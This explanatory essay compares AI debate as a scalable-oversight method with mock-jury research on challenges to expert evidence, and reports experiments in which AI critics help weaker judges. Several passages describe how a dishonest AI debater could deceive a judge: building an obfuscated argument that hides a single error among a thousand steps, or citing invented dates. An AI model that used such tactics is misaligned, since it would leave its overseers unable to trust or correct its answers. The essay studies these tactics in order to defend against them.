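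Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but the total counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. The honest debater asks a saved copy of the dishonest debater which meaning it intended, then attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If several copies give different replies, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

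The harassment psychologist could use "effect" in the same way, to mean either what the men did after seeing the material or the difference the material made. She measured only what they did, which doesn't show that the material made any difference. The employer's lawyer should get her to choose a meaning before she sees why it matters.

Barnes and colleagues thought questioning copies of a debater seemed to help in practice. Human debaters could only imitate this, for example by agreeing to replay part of the debate after an unexpected answer. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that a sufficiently evasive debater might find a way around it.

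### Arguments too large to search

Making a debater commit to specific claims helps only if the opponent knows which one to challenge. When Alice miscounted the primes below 1,000, Bob could always tell which half of her count was wrong. Suppose instead that her argument has a thousand steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, but he can only guess at a step, and 999 times out of 1,000 the judge will find nothing wrong with the step he picks. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*.

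Barnes had run into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

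It doesn't take much skill to construct such an argument. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second assertion is wrong because F is false, and if A is false, the first is wrong. So exactly one assertion is wrong, and nobody can tell which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way with a new statement, which gives four steps with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps and still only one error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument in ordinary language for every physics question they were studying.

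The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest expert may need one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives one reason. An AI model may reach an answer by a calculation that is short in the model's own terms but can become impossibly long when spelled out in steps a person can judge. Similarly, a physicist may distrust a line of argument because, in years of practice, problems that start that way have usually turned into a mess. That may be a good reason, but it is hard to justify to a layperson.

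A dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint, insisting that a long and correct argument must contain an error but that it can't say where. In both cases the judge hears one side defend a thousand steps and the other claim that one of them is wrong. Checking 20 steps at random would give the judge only a 2% chance of finding a single error, so finding 20 sound steps is very weak evidence that the whole argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion.

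In the harassment case, the psychologist's argument is short, and anyone trained in research methods can find what is missing from it. Obfuscation is a greater threat when an AI system defends a large program or a long chain of research, where people would most want help from a second system.

### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the error. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains or loses in proportion to his error, depending on whether she is right. The next round is about that claim, and a person judges the last one.

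Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten claims, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, and a person checks the claim. Nine times out of ten it is true, and she gains 0.1, the difference between 100% and 90%. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. So although Bob never finds the flaw, Alice gains nothing on average from the flaw staying hidden (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0).

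If Alice is honest and all ten claims are true, she should be able to win. Whether she can depends on how her conclusion rests on the claims. If the conclusion needs all ten, Bob can answer as before that one of them is false and he doesn't know which. He then gives each claim a 90% probability of being true and the conclusion a probability of zero. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can't show an error larger than 0.1 in his probability for any claim.

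A conclusion with more support is harder to deny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the studies on it. If there are 90 studies, 60 are favourable, and Bob has to reject 15 of those 60 before they are no longer a majority. If he can't say which 15, he has to give every favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice, who knows the studies are sound, can then show that his estimate for each one is off by 0.25.

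They express this difference with a number, ρ. Suppose that each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

For the drug studies, ρ is 4, because doubts of 25% about each favourable study are just enough to overturn the conclusion (4 × 0.25 = 1). For the ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. The lower ρ is, the more Bob has to misjudge individual claims to deny a true conclusion.

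Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every claim and her argument is stable enough. They also proved that if Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice, he can keep her from gaining on average by being dishonest, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. A July 2026 version corrected an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

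To keep out false answers, the procedure rejects Alice's answer if she can't find a stable argument for it, even when the answer is right. This clearly affects mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims into a form that a computer can check.

For a program, the procedure would push Alice to supply tests. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code but has a good idea of where bugs are likely. Bob can give those parts a low probability of being correct, and Alice then needs enough independent tests that the program would probably still be right even if one or two tests were unreliable.

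The judge learns less from Bob's estimates than from an ordinary opponent. A juror who hears that the psychologist's claim has a 30% chance of being true hasn't learned what a control group is for. The estimates are useful mainly for training AI models, where the result of the debate determines which answers are rewarded.

The proofs also assume that the final human judgment is correct. Their results hold on average over many questions, so a false answer can still win a particular debate. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The proofs show that good estimates exist, but their procedure for constructing them repeatedly compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which would take an infeasible amount of computing to find. An AI model would have to learn to make such estimates through training,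 and only experiments can show whether it would.

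## Whether jurors can use an objection to expert evidence

Suppose the employer's lawyer in the harassment case notices that the psychologist's study has no comparison group and gets her to admit it. Some jurors may then see how little they can conclude from the 12 men, and trust her less than they would trust a psychologist who had run a proper comparison. Others may conclude only that a good lawyer can embarrass any expert. Her credibility falls in both cases, so the fall alone doesn't show whether jurors understood the objection.

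Psychologists study this with mock jurors, who read or watch a simulated trial, give a verdict and rate the witnesses. Many of these experiments test the Supreme Court's assumption in *Daubert* that cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions from the judge would protect jurors from bad science.

### Learning and distrust

To find out whether jurors learn anything from a challenge to expert evidence, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the challenge, as Austin (2013) explains in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*. They write one version of the trial with a sound study and another with a flawed one, and present each with and without the challenge. Each mock juror gets one of the four combinations. If the challenge makes jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, it lowers trust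 in the flawed study more than in the sound one (a statistical interaction), whereas general scepticism lowers trust in both equally.

The invented figures below give the share of jurors who trust the psychologist's study.

| | Sound study | Flawed study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| Challenge that only spreads distrust | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Challenge that teaches | 63% | 35% | 28 points |

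Both challenges cut trust in the flawed study from 55% to 35%, but only the second helps jurors tell sound studies from flawed ones. A researcher who tested only the flawed study would miss this difference. If half of all studies are sound, jurors respond correctly (by trusting a sound study or doubting a flawed one) 55% of the time without a challenge, 55% after the first and 64% after the second.

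General scepticism can still improve decisions if bad evidence is common. The first challenge would raise correct responses from 49% to 61% if 80% of the studies that reached court were flawed, but would lower them from 61% to 49% if 80% were sound. Whether an opponent who objects to everything helps or harms jurors therefore depends on how well the trial judge has screened the evidence. *Can Experts Help Jurors to Evaluate Eyewitness Evidence*, a 2011 review of experts who testify about eyewitnesses, argues that such testimony should aim to help jurors tell good eyewitness evidence from bad. That goal is more useful than general scepticism when nobody knows how much of the evidence is bad.

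Sensitivity is also harder to detect than scepticism. An experiment with 200 jurors, 50 in each of the four combinations, would probably detect the first challenge's effect, because it lowers trust by 20 points overall and chance alone typically moves that figure by about 7. The experiment would probably miss the second challenge's effect, because it widens the difference between the studies by 18 points and chance typically moves that figure by about 14. Ratings on a scale reduce the problem because they are more precise than yes-or-no answers. Still, a small experiment that finds scepticism and no sensitivity is better evidence that the challenge made jurors sceptical than that it failed to make them sensitive.

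### Flaws that jurors notice without help

In 2009, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez used the harassment case to test three kinds of flaw. In the sound version, the psychologist randomly assigned men to see either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, and a woman then interviewed each man without knowing which he had seen. One flawed version had no control group because it left out the men who saw ordinary advertisements. In another, a different woman interviewed each group. This is a confound, meaning another difference between the groups that could explain the result. In the third, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have influenced the result (experimenter bias).

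Nobody in the trial pointed out these flaws. The mock jurors, who were members of the public, rated the evidence lower than the sound version only when the control group was missing. Their verdicts didn't differ between versions.

In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) found the same pattern in a criminal case. They paid 223 jury-eligible people in southern California to read a 16-page summary of a trial in which a girl accused her stepfather of touching her sexually. A psychologist for the defence described a memory experiment in which 200 ten-year-olds had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it. In the sound version, half of the children got neutral questions and half got suggestive ones. In the version without a control group, all the children got suggestive questions. In the confounded version, the neutral questions were about the main events and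 the suggestive ones were about minor details, so the psychologist couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from suggestion or from the details being easier to forget. In the biased version, the person asking the questions knew what results to expect.

Again, jurors rated the sound study significantly higher than the one without a control group, but not significantly higher than the confounded or biased versions. Yet McAuliff and Duckworth found that 86% of those who read the confounded version knew that only the children who got suggestive questions had been asked about minor details. Of those who read the biased version, 90% knew that the questioner had been told what to expect. These jurors apparently didn't see why those facts mattered. An opponent who merely stated the flaw would have told them something they already knew.

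Jurors don't always notice even a missing control group. In *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws*, McAuliff divided jurors by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Only jurors who scored high found the defendant liable more often and rated the evidence more favourably when the expert's study had a control group. Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science includes missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise, but the results of the individual experiments are more mixed.

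Austin cites an experiment by Schweitzer and Saks (2009) in which people were less critical of scientific evidence when they encountered it in a trial than when they read it outside one. Jurors may assume that a trial judge has already checked the evidence, but the trial judges who read the harassment materials did not screen out the flawed studies.

### Opposing experts

An opposing expert seems well placed to explain a flaw, and according to Kovera's laboratory website, experts identify the flaws when a lawyer asks them to testify against bad research. If jurors still misjudge the evidence, the failure occurs after the expert has identified the flaws.

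Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 with a written transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. In different versions, the defence expert's study was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. The mock jurors, who were members of the public, read testimony from no opposing expert, from a prosecution expert who disagreed without discussing the study's methods, or from one who explained what was wrong with them. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when a prosecution expert testified. It made no difference whether the defence expert's study was sound or whether the prosecution expert discussed its methods.

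So when the study was sound, the defendant was worse off because the prosecution had found an expert to dispute it. McAuliff and Duckworth note that when the opposing expert discussed methods, jurors did rate the study with a control group differently from the one without. The difference was only marginally significant, though, and it didn't carry over to verdicts.

In 2009, Levett and Kovera repeated the design with a sexual harassment trial that mock jurors watched. The plaintiff's expert described a study that either had a control group or lacked one. Jurors again trusted this expert less whenever an opponent testified, but this time there was clearer evidence of learning. When the opponent explained the problem, jurors rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without, and its author as more competent. But their verdicts and their estimates of how likely the plaintiff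 was to have faced a hostile workplace did not follow those ratings.

Kovera's website attributes the general distrust to two rules of thumb, that experts are "hired guns" and that disagreement between them means their field has reached no consensus. Both have some truth in them, but the second would badly mislead a jury in a field where nearly all specialists agree, because an opposing expert can undermine a sound one just by appearing. The defence of debate assumes that the judge will weigh what each side says, but these jurors seem to have drawn a conclusion from the mere presence of an opposing expert.

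An opposing expert can also undo what the first expert taught jurors. Cutler and Penrod described a 1995 experiment on eyewitnesses who had seen a crime under good or bad conditions. Jurors who heard one expert on memory paid more attention to those conditions when deciding whether to believe the eyewitness. Jurors who also heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of the eyewitness and paid less attention to the conditions. In a related 2004 experiment, Devenport and Cutler found that an opposing expert reduced the first expert's credibility and lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

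Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, tried to improve the use of opposing experts. Across three experiments, involving a harassment trial, research on suggestible children and a murder trial, a traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony. The last experiment added changes meant to counter jurors' attitudes towards experts and the influence of credentials. Levett concluded that these changes might have potential but needed more testing.

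Jones and Kovera (2015) later had the opposing expert use a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the first expert's study and explain how they invalidated its conclusions. According to Kovera's article, this helped jurors make better-informed decisions where spoken testimony had not. The demonstration explained why a fact about the study meant that its conclusion didn't follow, a connection that the jurors in McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment had missed.

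### Cross-examination about methods

A cross-examiner has to teach jurors through the first expert's own answers. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert tested whether this works in 1999 with undergraduates, again using a harassment case. One group heard a lawyer question the expert about her research methods, and the other heard questions about her qualifications. The flaw in the research concerned construct validity, which is whether a study measures what it claims to. A study of harassment might count how often a man smiles at a woman, which may have little to do with harassment. Questions about methods did not help the students tell good research from bad. They relied on simpler cues, such as whether the people in the study were students or workers, and were less persuaded by studies of students.

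Austin and Kovera (2015) chose an easier flaw and gave the lawyer more time. Undergraduates heard an eyewitness expert describe a study that either had a control group or lacked one, followed by either a long cross-examination about the study's methods or an attack on the expert's credentials. Those who heard the long cross-examination rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one, while those who heard the attack on credentials rated both highly. The design is meant to detect this interaction, and Austin calls the result the first evidence that cross-examination can protect jurors from unreliable science. She warns that psychology students may have learned about control groups in class, so other jurors might benefit less.

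Her next experiment tested harder flaws on 192 mock jurors, who watched a video of a civil trial in which a psychologist had measured a student's intelligence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises the version she published with Kovera in 2019, under the name Chorn. Some jurors heard about a test with high reliability, meaning it gives consistent results, and others about one with only average reliability. In another version of the trial, the psychologist might have been biased, because she had tested only children who school officials thought might need remedial classes.

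The expert explained reliability and validity to the jury before the cross-examination began. The lawyer then asked her how they applied to her test, and she admitted any weakness. Jurors who heard this were no better at judging the test than jurors who heard a cross-examination that left out reliability and validity. Austin also tried having a judge ask the questions instead of a lawyer, in case jurors paid more attention to one than the other, but it made no difference. Chorn and Kovera wrote that it was "unclear what else could be incorporated" to help jurors evaluate the methods.

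This is stronger evidence against cross-examination than the 1999 result, because the expert conceded the point in plain terms. But average reliability is a less serious fault than a missing control group, so jurors who weren't troubled by it may not have been badly wrong. The experiment also split its 192 jurors among at least six combinations of test and cross-examination, an average of 32 or fewer in each, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

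Other experiments put a strong expert and a weak one in the same trial. Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarises one in which 55 college students listened to a civil case. Half heard both experts cross-examined, which helped them recognise the weaker one. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), all the mock jurors heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials, and half also heard one that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research. Those jurors were more likely to return the verdict that the stronger evidence supported.

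These results are encouraging because juries often have to choose between two experts. But Austin objects that the lawyers in the smaller experiment attacked the weak expert's methods but only the strong expert's credibility. Salerno and colleagues also aimed the additional questions at the weaker side. Neither experiment tested what happens when an opponent attacks sound research just as vigorously, as the attorneys in Kovera's survey planned to do.

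Some questions damage an expert's credibility regardless of the answer. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders, a lawyer in a rape trial began cross-examining a psychologist with a question that cast doubt on the psychologist's credibility. Mock jurors thought less of the expert whether the expert admitted the accusation, denied it or never answered because the other side objected. The same tactic did not hurt the credibility of the alleged victim. Perhaps jurors felt able to judge her account for themselves but relied on reputation when judging an expert.

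The systematic review *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* mentions an experiment in which cross-examination completely reversed the effect of an expert's testimony. Critics object that the questioning went beyond what a real court would allow, and that mock trials on other subjects have not produced such a reversal.

### Hair, fingerprints and bite marks

In experiments on forensic evidence, an objection often has a large effect on verdicts. Eastwood and Caldwell (2015), in *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, gave 155 mock jurors a sexual assault trial in which a forensic witness overstated what a hair comparison could prove. A defence expert who explained the limits of the method increased the number of not-guilty verdicts. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts.

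Eastwood and Caldwell concluded that opposing experts may be an effective safeguard against invalid testimony. That is plausible, but the hair testimony was invalid in every version of the trial, so a defence expert who made jurors doubt all forensic witnesses would have increased acquittals as much as one who taught them about hair comparison. The experiment shows that jurors can act on an objection, but it does not show that they would reject an unsound one.

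*Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) reports a much larger experiment on fingerprint evidence, in which 1,716 adults eligible for jury service considered a mock robbery trial. The results given here come from a summary by CSAFE, a research centre on forensic statistics. When jurors heard only the prosecution's fingerprint expert, 76% voted to convict. That share fell to 58% when a defence expert explained the general risk of error in fingerprint comparison, to 38% when the defence expert had examined the print and found it unsuitable for comparison, and to 32% when the defence expert said the print came from someone other than the defendant.

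The smallest of these effects comes from an objection that applies to every fingerprint. Jurors who learn that examiners sometimes make mistakes can't use that fact to tell a correct match from a false one, so they can only trust both less. That may still be an improvement, since Mitchell says jurors come to trial believing fingerprint evidence is generally reliable, and many may have believed it too firmly. Whether an 18-point drop is too large or too small depends on how often examiners are wrong.

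In the two versions with larger effects, the defence expert had new evidence about this particular print, which a juror would be right to take seriously. But Mitchell and Garrett didn't compare a mistaken match with a correct one. If a partisan expert could say the same things about a correct match and cut convictions from 76% to 32%, the procedure would free many guilty defendants. The effect also depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, so a rebuttal can change a verdict by giving jurors a reason to act on a preference they already had.

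Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science*, came closer to testing sensitivity. They recruited jurors at a county courthouse and gave them a hypothetical case that relied on a dentist's comparison of bite marks. In some versions, a lawyer got the dentist to admit that his interpretation rested on subjective judgment. In others, he admitted knowing things about the case that had no bearing on the marks but might have influenced him, such as a suspect's criminal record. After either admission, jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict than when the lawyers didn't raise the matter.

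Their results also suggest that an examiner can avoid this loss by working blind. A case manager at the laboratory can pass on only the information the examiner needs for the comparison, and reveal the rest after the examiner has recorded a conclusion. If jurors distrust an examiner who knew too much but still trust one who didn't, they are responding to how the expert did the work, not just to the lawyer's questions. Jurors would then be somewhat sensitive to bias, at least in this setting.

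### Why a challenge sometimes teaches and sometimes does not

Jurors' ability to use an objection depends most clearly on the type of flaw it identifies. According to Chorn and Kovera, cross-examination successfully taught jurors about missing control groups in two experiments, but it has failed to teach them about construct validity or about tests by a psychologist who knew what to expect. Opposing experts have shown a slight ability to teach jurors about control groups, but not about confounds. Jurors often half notice a missing control group without help, so an opponent only has to strengthen their suspicion, whereas the opponent has to explain a confound from scratch.

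A challenge seems to work best on the flaw that jurors were most likely to notice anyway, and to do little about flaws they would never have thought to ask about. This is a problem for the argument that an opponent makes up for what a judge doesn't know.

The label researchers give a flaw doesn't determine how hard jurors find it to recognize, though. Thompson and Scurich's dentist and Chorn and Kovera's psychologist both had information that could have influenced their results, yet jurors seem to have held it only against the dentist. One possible reason is that people know the idea of investigators deciding too early that a suspect is guilty. Fewer have probably thought about how an examiner's expectations could change a child's score on an intelligence test, because scoring looks like simple counting. The two experiments also made different comparisons, since Thompson and Scurich mainly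 compared trials in which the lawyers raised the issue with trials in which they didn't.

Explaining the principle appears to help when jurors can follow the explanation to its conclusion, as they could with the visual demonstration in Jones and Kovera's experiment and the long cross-examination in Austin and Kovera's. Laypeople can learn the ideas involved. Austin cites research by Fong, Krantz and Nisbett showing that training outside a courtroom improves how they reason about everyday problems. But Kovera points out that many doctoral programmes in psychology teach research methods in semester-long courses. A lawyer has perhaps an hour, and must teach the jury by questioning a witness who doesn't want them to learn.

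The timing of the explanation may also matter. Ramirez, Zemba and Geiselman (1996) studied a standard instruction that judges read to juries about eyewitness reliability. In one of their experiments, jurors who heard it before the evidence paid more attention to how well the witness had been able to see. Jurors who heard it afterwards only became more sceptical of the witness. The first group could use the instruction to sort the evidence as it came in, while the second had already formed an impression and could only discount that impression. Jurors are nearly always in the second group's position when they hear an opponent's objection, because it comes after the evidence it concerns.

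The instruction that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Daubert* is unlikely to help, no matter when the judge gives it, because it concerns the burden of proof. It explains how sure jurors must be before finding against someone, not how to judge a study. Many jurors don't absorb even that. In a survey that Austin cites, fewer than a third of jurors who had served in criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case.

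Jurors can learn from other instructions, however, and in experiments on confessions a judge's instructions unexpectedly made them more discerning than expert testimony did. Across 83 samples with 24,860 participants, the instructions reduced convictions only when police had coerced the confession, which shows sensitivity to the coercion. Expert testimony reduced convictions whether or not the confession was coerced, which shows general scepticism. Jurors don't need to understand an experiment to see what is wrong with a forced confession, so a reminder from the judge may be enough. They often lack the concept they need to assess expert evidence, so the same reminder might do nothing there.

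Jurors could also learn from a neutral teacher before the experts testify. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors Evaluate Forensic Expert Testimony* tests a video in which a narrator explains what forensic experts do and how they might testify. *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*, written by the video's creators, reports that adults eligible for jury service learned how to identify low-quality testimony in two studies. Jurors have no reason to suspect that the narrator is paid to favor one side. But the video's makers can't know which flaw will matter in a particular trial, whereas an opponent can teach jurors the specific science the case requires.

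Jurors may also listen more closely to a partisan expert than to a neutral one. Brekke and colleagues found in 1991 that jurors who heard a partisan expert questioned by lawyers remembered more of the testimony, and found the trial more interesting, than jurors who heard a court-appointed expert questioned by a judge. Jurors who remember more testimony don't necessarily evaluate it better, however. When Austin and Kovera compared experts hired by the defence with experts appointed by the court, neither kind helped jurors evaluate the research.

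As a compromise, some courts in Australia and Canada have the opposing experts meet without the lawyers before the trial and write a joint report. The experts then testify together, only on the points where they disagree, and question each other. This could weaken the impression that a field has no consensus, because the jury first hears what both experts accept. This procedure also resembles AI debate more closely than ordinary cross-examination does, because the person questioning each expert understands the subject.

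### Ratings that don't reach the verdict

Jurors sometimes rate a flawed study lower without letting the flaw affect their decision. This happened in Levett and Kovera's second experiment and in the two experiments that compared three kinds of flaw, where jurors marked down only the study without a control group. But in McAuliff's study, jurors who scored high in need for cognition also took the missing control group into account in their verdicts. Older studies of opposing experts also found that ratings could change without affecting decisions. In a simulated age discrimination case, for example, jurors thought the plaintiff's expert less credible when another expert disagreed, but awarded the same damages.

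In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) found the same gap even among people trained in research. They gave short descriptions of criminal cases to members of the public and to people with doctorates, about 90 in each of four samples. Each case came with a summary of a study on false memories that suggested the suspect might be innocent. The study had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. Both groups considered the larger studies more reliable, and those with doctorates also gave more credit to replications and to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. None of these differences between studies affected how guilty either group thought the suspect was.

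A juror who discounts an expert and reaches the same verdict may still be rational. The rest of the evidence may be strong enough to decide the case, and a study of memory in general gives little indication of whether one witness is mistaken. If the expert's testimony should change the probability of guilt by only a few points, so should learning that it is worthless, and a small experiment won't detect a change that small. An unchanged verdict is more worrying in a trial like the fingerprint case, where the verdict depends mostly on the expert's evidence.

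In AI debate, the judge usually decides the same question that the experts dispute. A juror who has judged whether a study is sound must still decide whether the employer is liable, so a verdict is an imprecise measure of whether jurors took an objection into account. Their rating of the study is more comparable to a debate judge's decision.

### What a mock jury leaves out

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of them. Many read a summary instead of sitting through a trial, and can reread a passage they didn't follow, which real jurors usually can't do with testimony. McAuliff and Duckworth think written materials probably made little difference, citing an experiment on eyewitness experts that got much the same results on paper and on video. Wiechert and colleagues are more cautious about their own brief descriptions, and say their results are not direct evidence of how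 jurors behave.

The evidence is also limited because few research groups have run experiments that varied both the soundness of an expert's study and the challenge to it. Kovera took part in most of these experiments, and several of her co-authors were her students. She and her co-authors reused similar cases and flaws, which makes the results easier to compare, but a peculiarity of the materials could affect many of the results at once.

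Real verdicts don't easily show whether jurors can use an objection to expert evidence. The Jury Expert, a publication on jury research, explains that collections of criminal appeals are no use for comparing verdicts, because every defendant in them was found guilty. Civil cases with and without an opposing expert differ in many other ways, such as how much money is at stake. Researchers can interview jurors after a trial, but jurors may not know what influenced them, and usually nobody can be certain whether their verdict was right.

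Most of these experiments also leave out deliberation, in which a juror who understood an objection can explain it to those who didn't. Salerno and colleagues had mock jurors deliberate until they agreed, and recorded how much of their discussion of the experts concerned the research and how much concerned things like credentials. One prediction was that talk about credentials would lead groups astray, and a competing one was that it would help if it came from jurors who already favoured the stronger evidence. The results supported the second prediction. Groups were more likely to reach the right verdict when those jurors spent a larger share of their comments on credentials and similar matters. Salerno and colleagues suggest that these jurors had used the science to work out which expert was right, then won over the others with arguments that were easier to follow. A juror who had picked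 the wrong expert could presumably have persuaded others in the same way.

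## Whether judges of AI debates check objections or defer to them

An AI judge can check an objection to a computer program by working through the program itself, or it can accept the objection without checking. The verdict may be the same either way, but a judge that never checks will repeat all the critic's mistakes. In the hidden-passage experiments, software did much of the checking by marking which quotations were genuine. In other experiments, judges have no such help and must assess the objection themselves.

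### An objection to check and an objection to trust

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI models wrote programs for competition problems. One problem is like drawing up an organisation chart in which each person counts everyone in their own branch, including themselves. The program must arrange a given number of people so that the counts add up to a given total, or answer "No" if no arrangement works. With three people, the boss counts 3 and the other two count at least 1 each, so the total can't be below 5. But one program rejected a total as too small only if it was less than the number of people. Given three people and a total of 3, it answered "Yes" and produced a chart whose total was 5.

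Without a critic, the AI judge checked the program against the problem's sample cases and one trivial case, found no fault, and accepted it. When a critic took part, it argued that the program set the lowest possible total too low. The judge didn't have to trust the critic, because it could check this claim by adding 3, 1 and 1. It redid the calculation itself, made up a test that neither side had tried, and rejected the program.

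For one debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One AI debater argued that the United States had banned these flights and so held back an existing market. It mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the aviation authority had prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973. The other argued that the government had only paid for exploratory research, and objected that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

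The objection is logical but starts from a false premise. A judge who remembers Concorde will notice the false premise, but one who doesn't has no way to test either of the two confident accounts, because the researchers told participants not to look anything up. The dates don't help much, since a dishonest debater could invent some.

### Debate against a judge working alone

The earlier evidence on tasks without a hidden text was mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on nine tasks. In some, only the debaters could read the article. In others, such as mathematics and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy on all the tasks. But consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time,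 so Kenton and colleagues also had each judge answer without help.

When no information was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5, a fairly weak judge, did slightly better with debate than alone, and a judge of similar strength showed no clear gain. The weakest judge did better alone, as did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the weakest judge couldn't learn much from the arguments and that the debaters were no more capable than the strongest judge.

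In other cases, the expert argued for the answer it believed. When it argued alone, judges were about equally convinced whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though they also rejected a few more right ones.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues that researchers should compare debate with a lone adviser who chooses which answer to defend. If the truth is easier to argue for, an adviser trained to be convincing will choose to defend it, and so may do well without an opponent. A researcher who had run consultancy experiments replied that assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time makes comparisons cleaner, because a judge can't score well by blind trust. That is a good reason to assign answers this way in an experiment, but someone deciding whether to pay for a second AI model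 needs Roger's comparison.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used an adviser like Roger's. An AI model, the expert, wrote and defended an answer, and nobody told it to defend one it thought was wrong. A second copy of the model acted as critic and declared whether it agreed. The critic succeeded by assessing the answer correctly, so it gained nothing by attacking a sound one. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the same judge saw the expert's answer and defence without a critic.

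The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see each problem and answer in full. Hidden tests showed whether each program worked, and each puzzle had one correct grid.

Most of the answers were right, so a judge could score high accuracy by accepting all of them. If 75 of 100 answers were right, such a judge would be 75% accurate but never catch a mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, the average of separate scores for how well the judge handles right answers and wrong answers. That judge would score about 43 out of 100.

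Adding the critic raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three expert-judge pairings and made no detectable difference in two others. In the table, an error means accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. The last column shows how often the judge checked for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Expert and judge | Task | Gain in score | Judge's errors without critic | Critic's errors | Judge's errors with critic | Judge checked, without → with critic |
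|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 20% | 11% | 12% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 19% | 9% | 8% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 30% | 22% | 19% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 18% | 20% | 17% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 24% | 24% | 22% | 67% → 53% |

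In the last two pairings, the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points, but not gains as large as those in the other three.

Where the critic helped, it mainly led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers. As a share of all answers, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the first pairing, about 26% of the expert's programs were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 61% of those without a critic and 33% with one. It rejected correct programs about as rarely with the critic as without. So the critic made this judge more sensitive to quality, whereas opposing experts often made mock jurors sceptical of everyone.

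Because the critic was free to agree, its agreement was also evidence that a program was right. In the same pairing, 74% of all programs were right, compared with 91% of those the critic endorsed. When the critic objected, the program was wrong 85% of the time.

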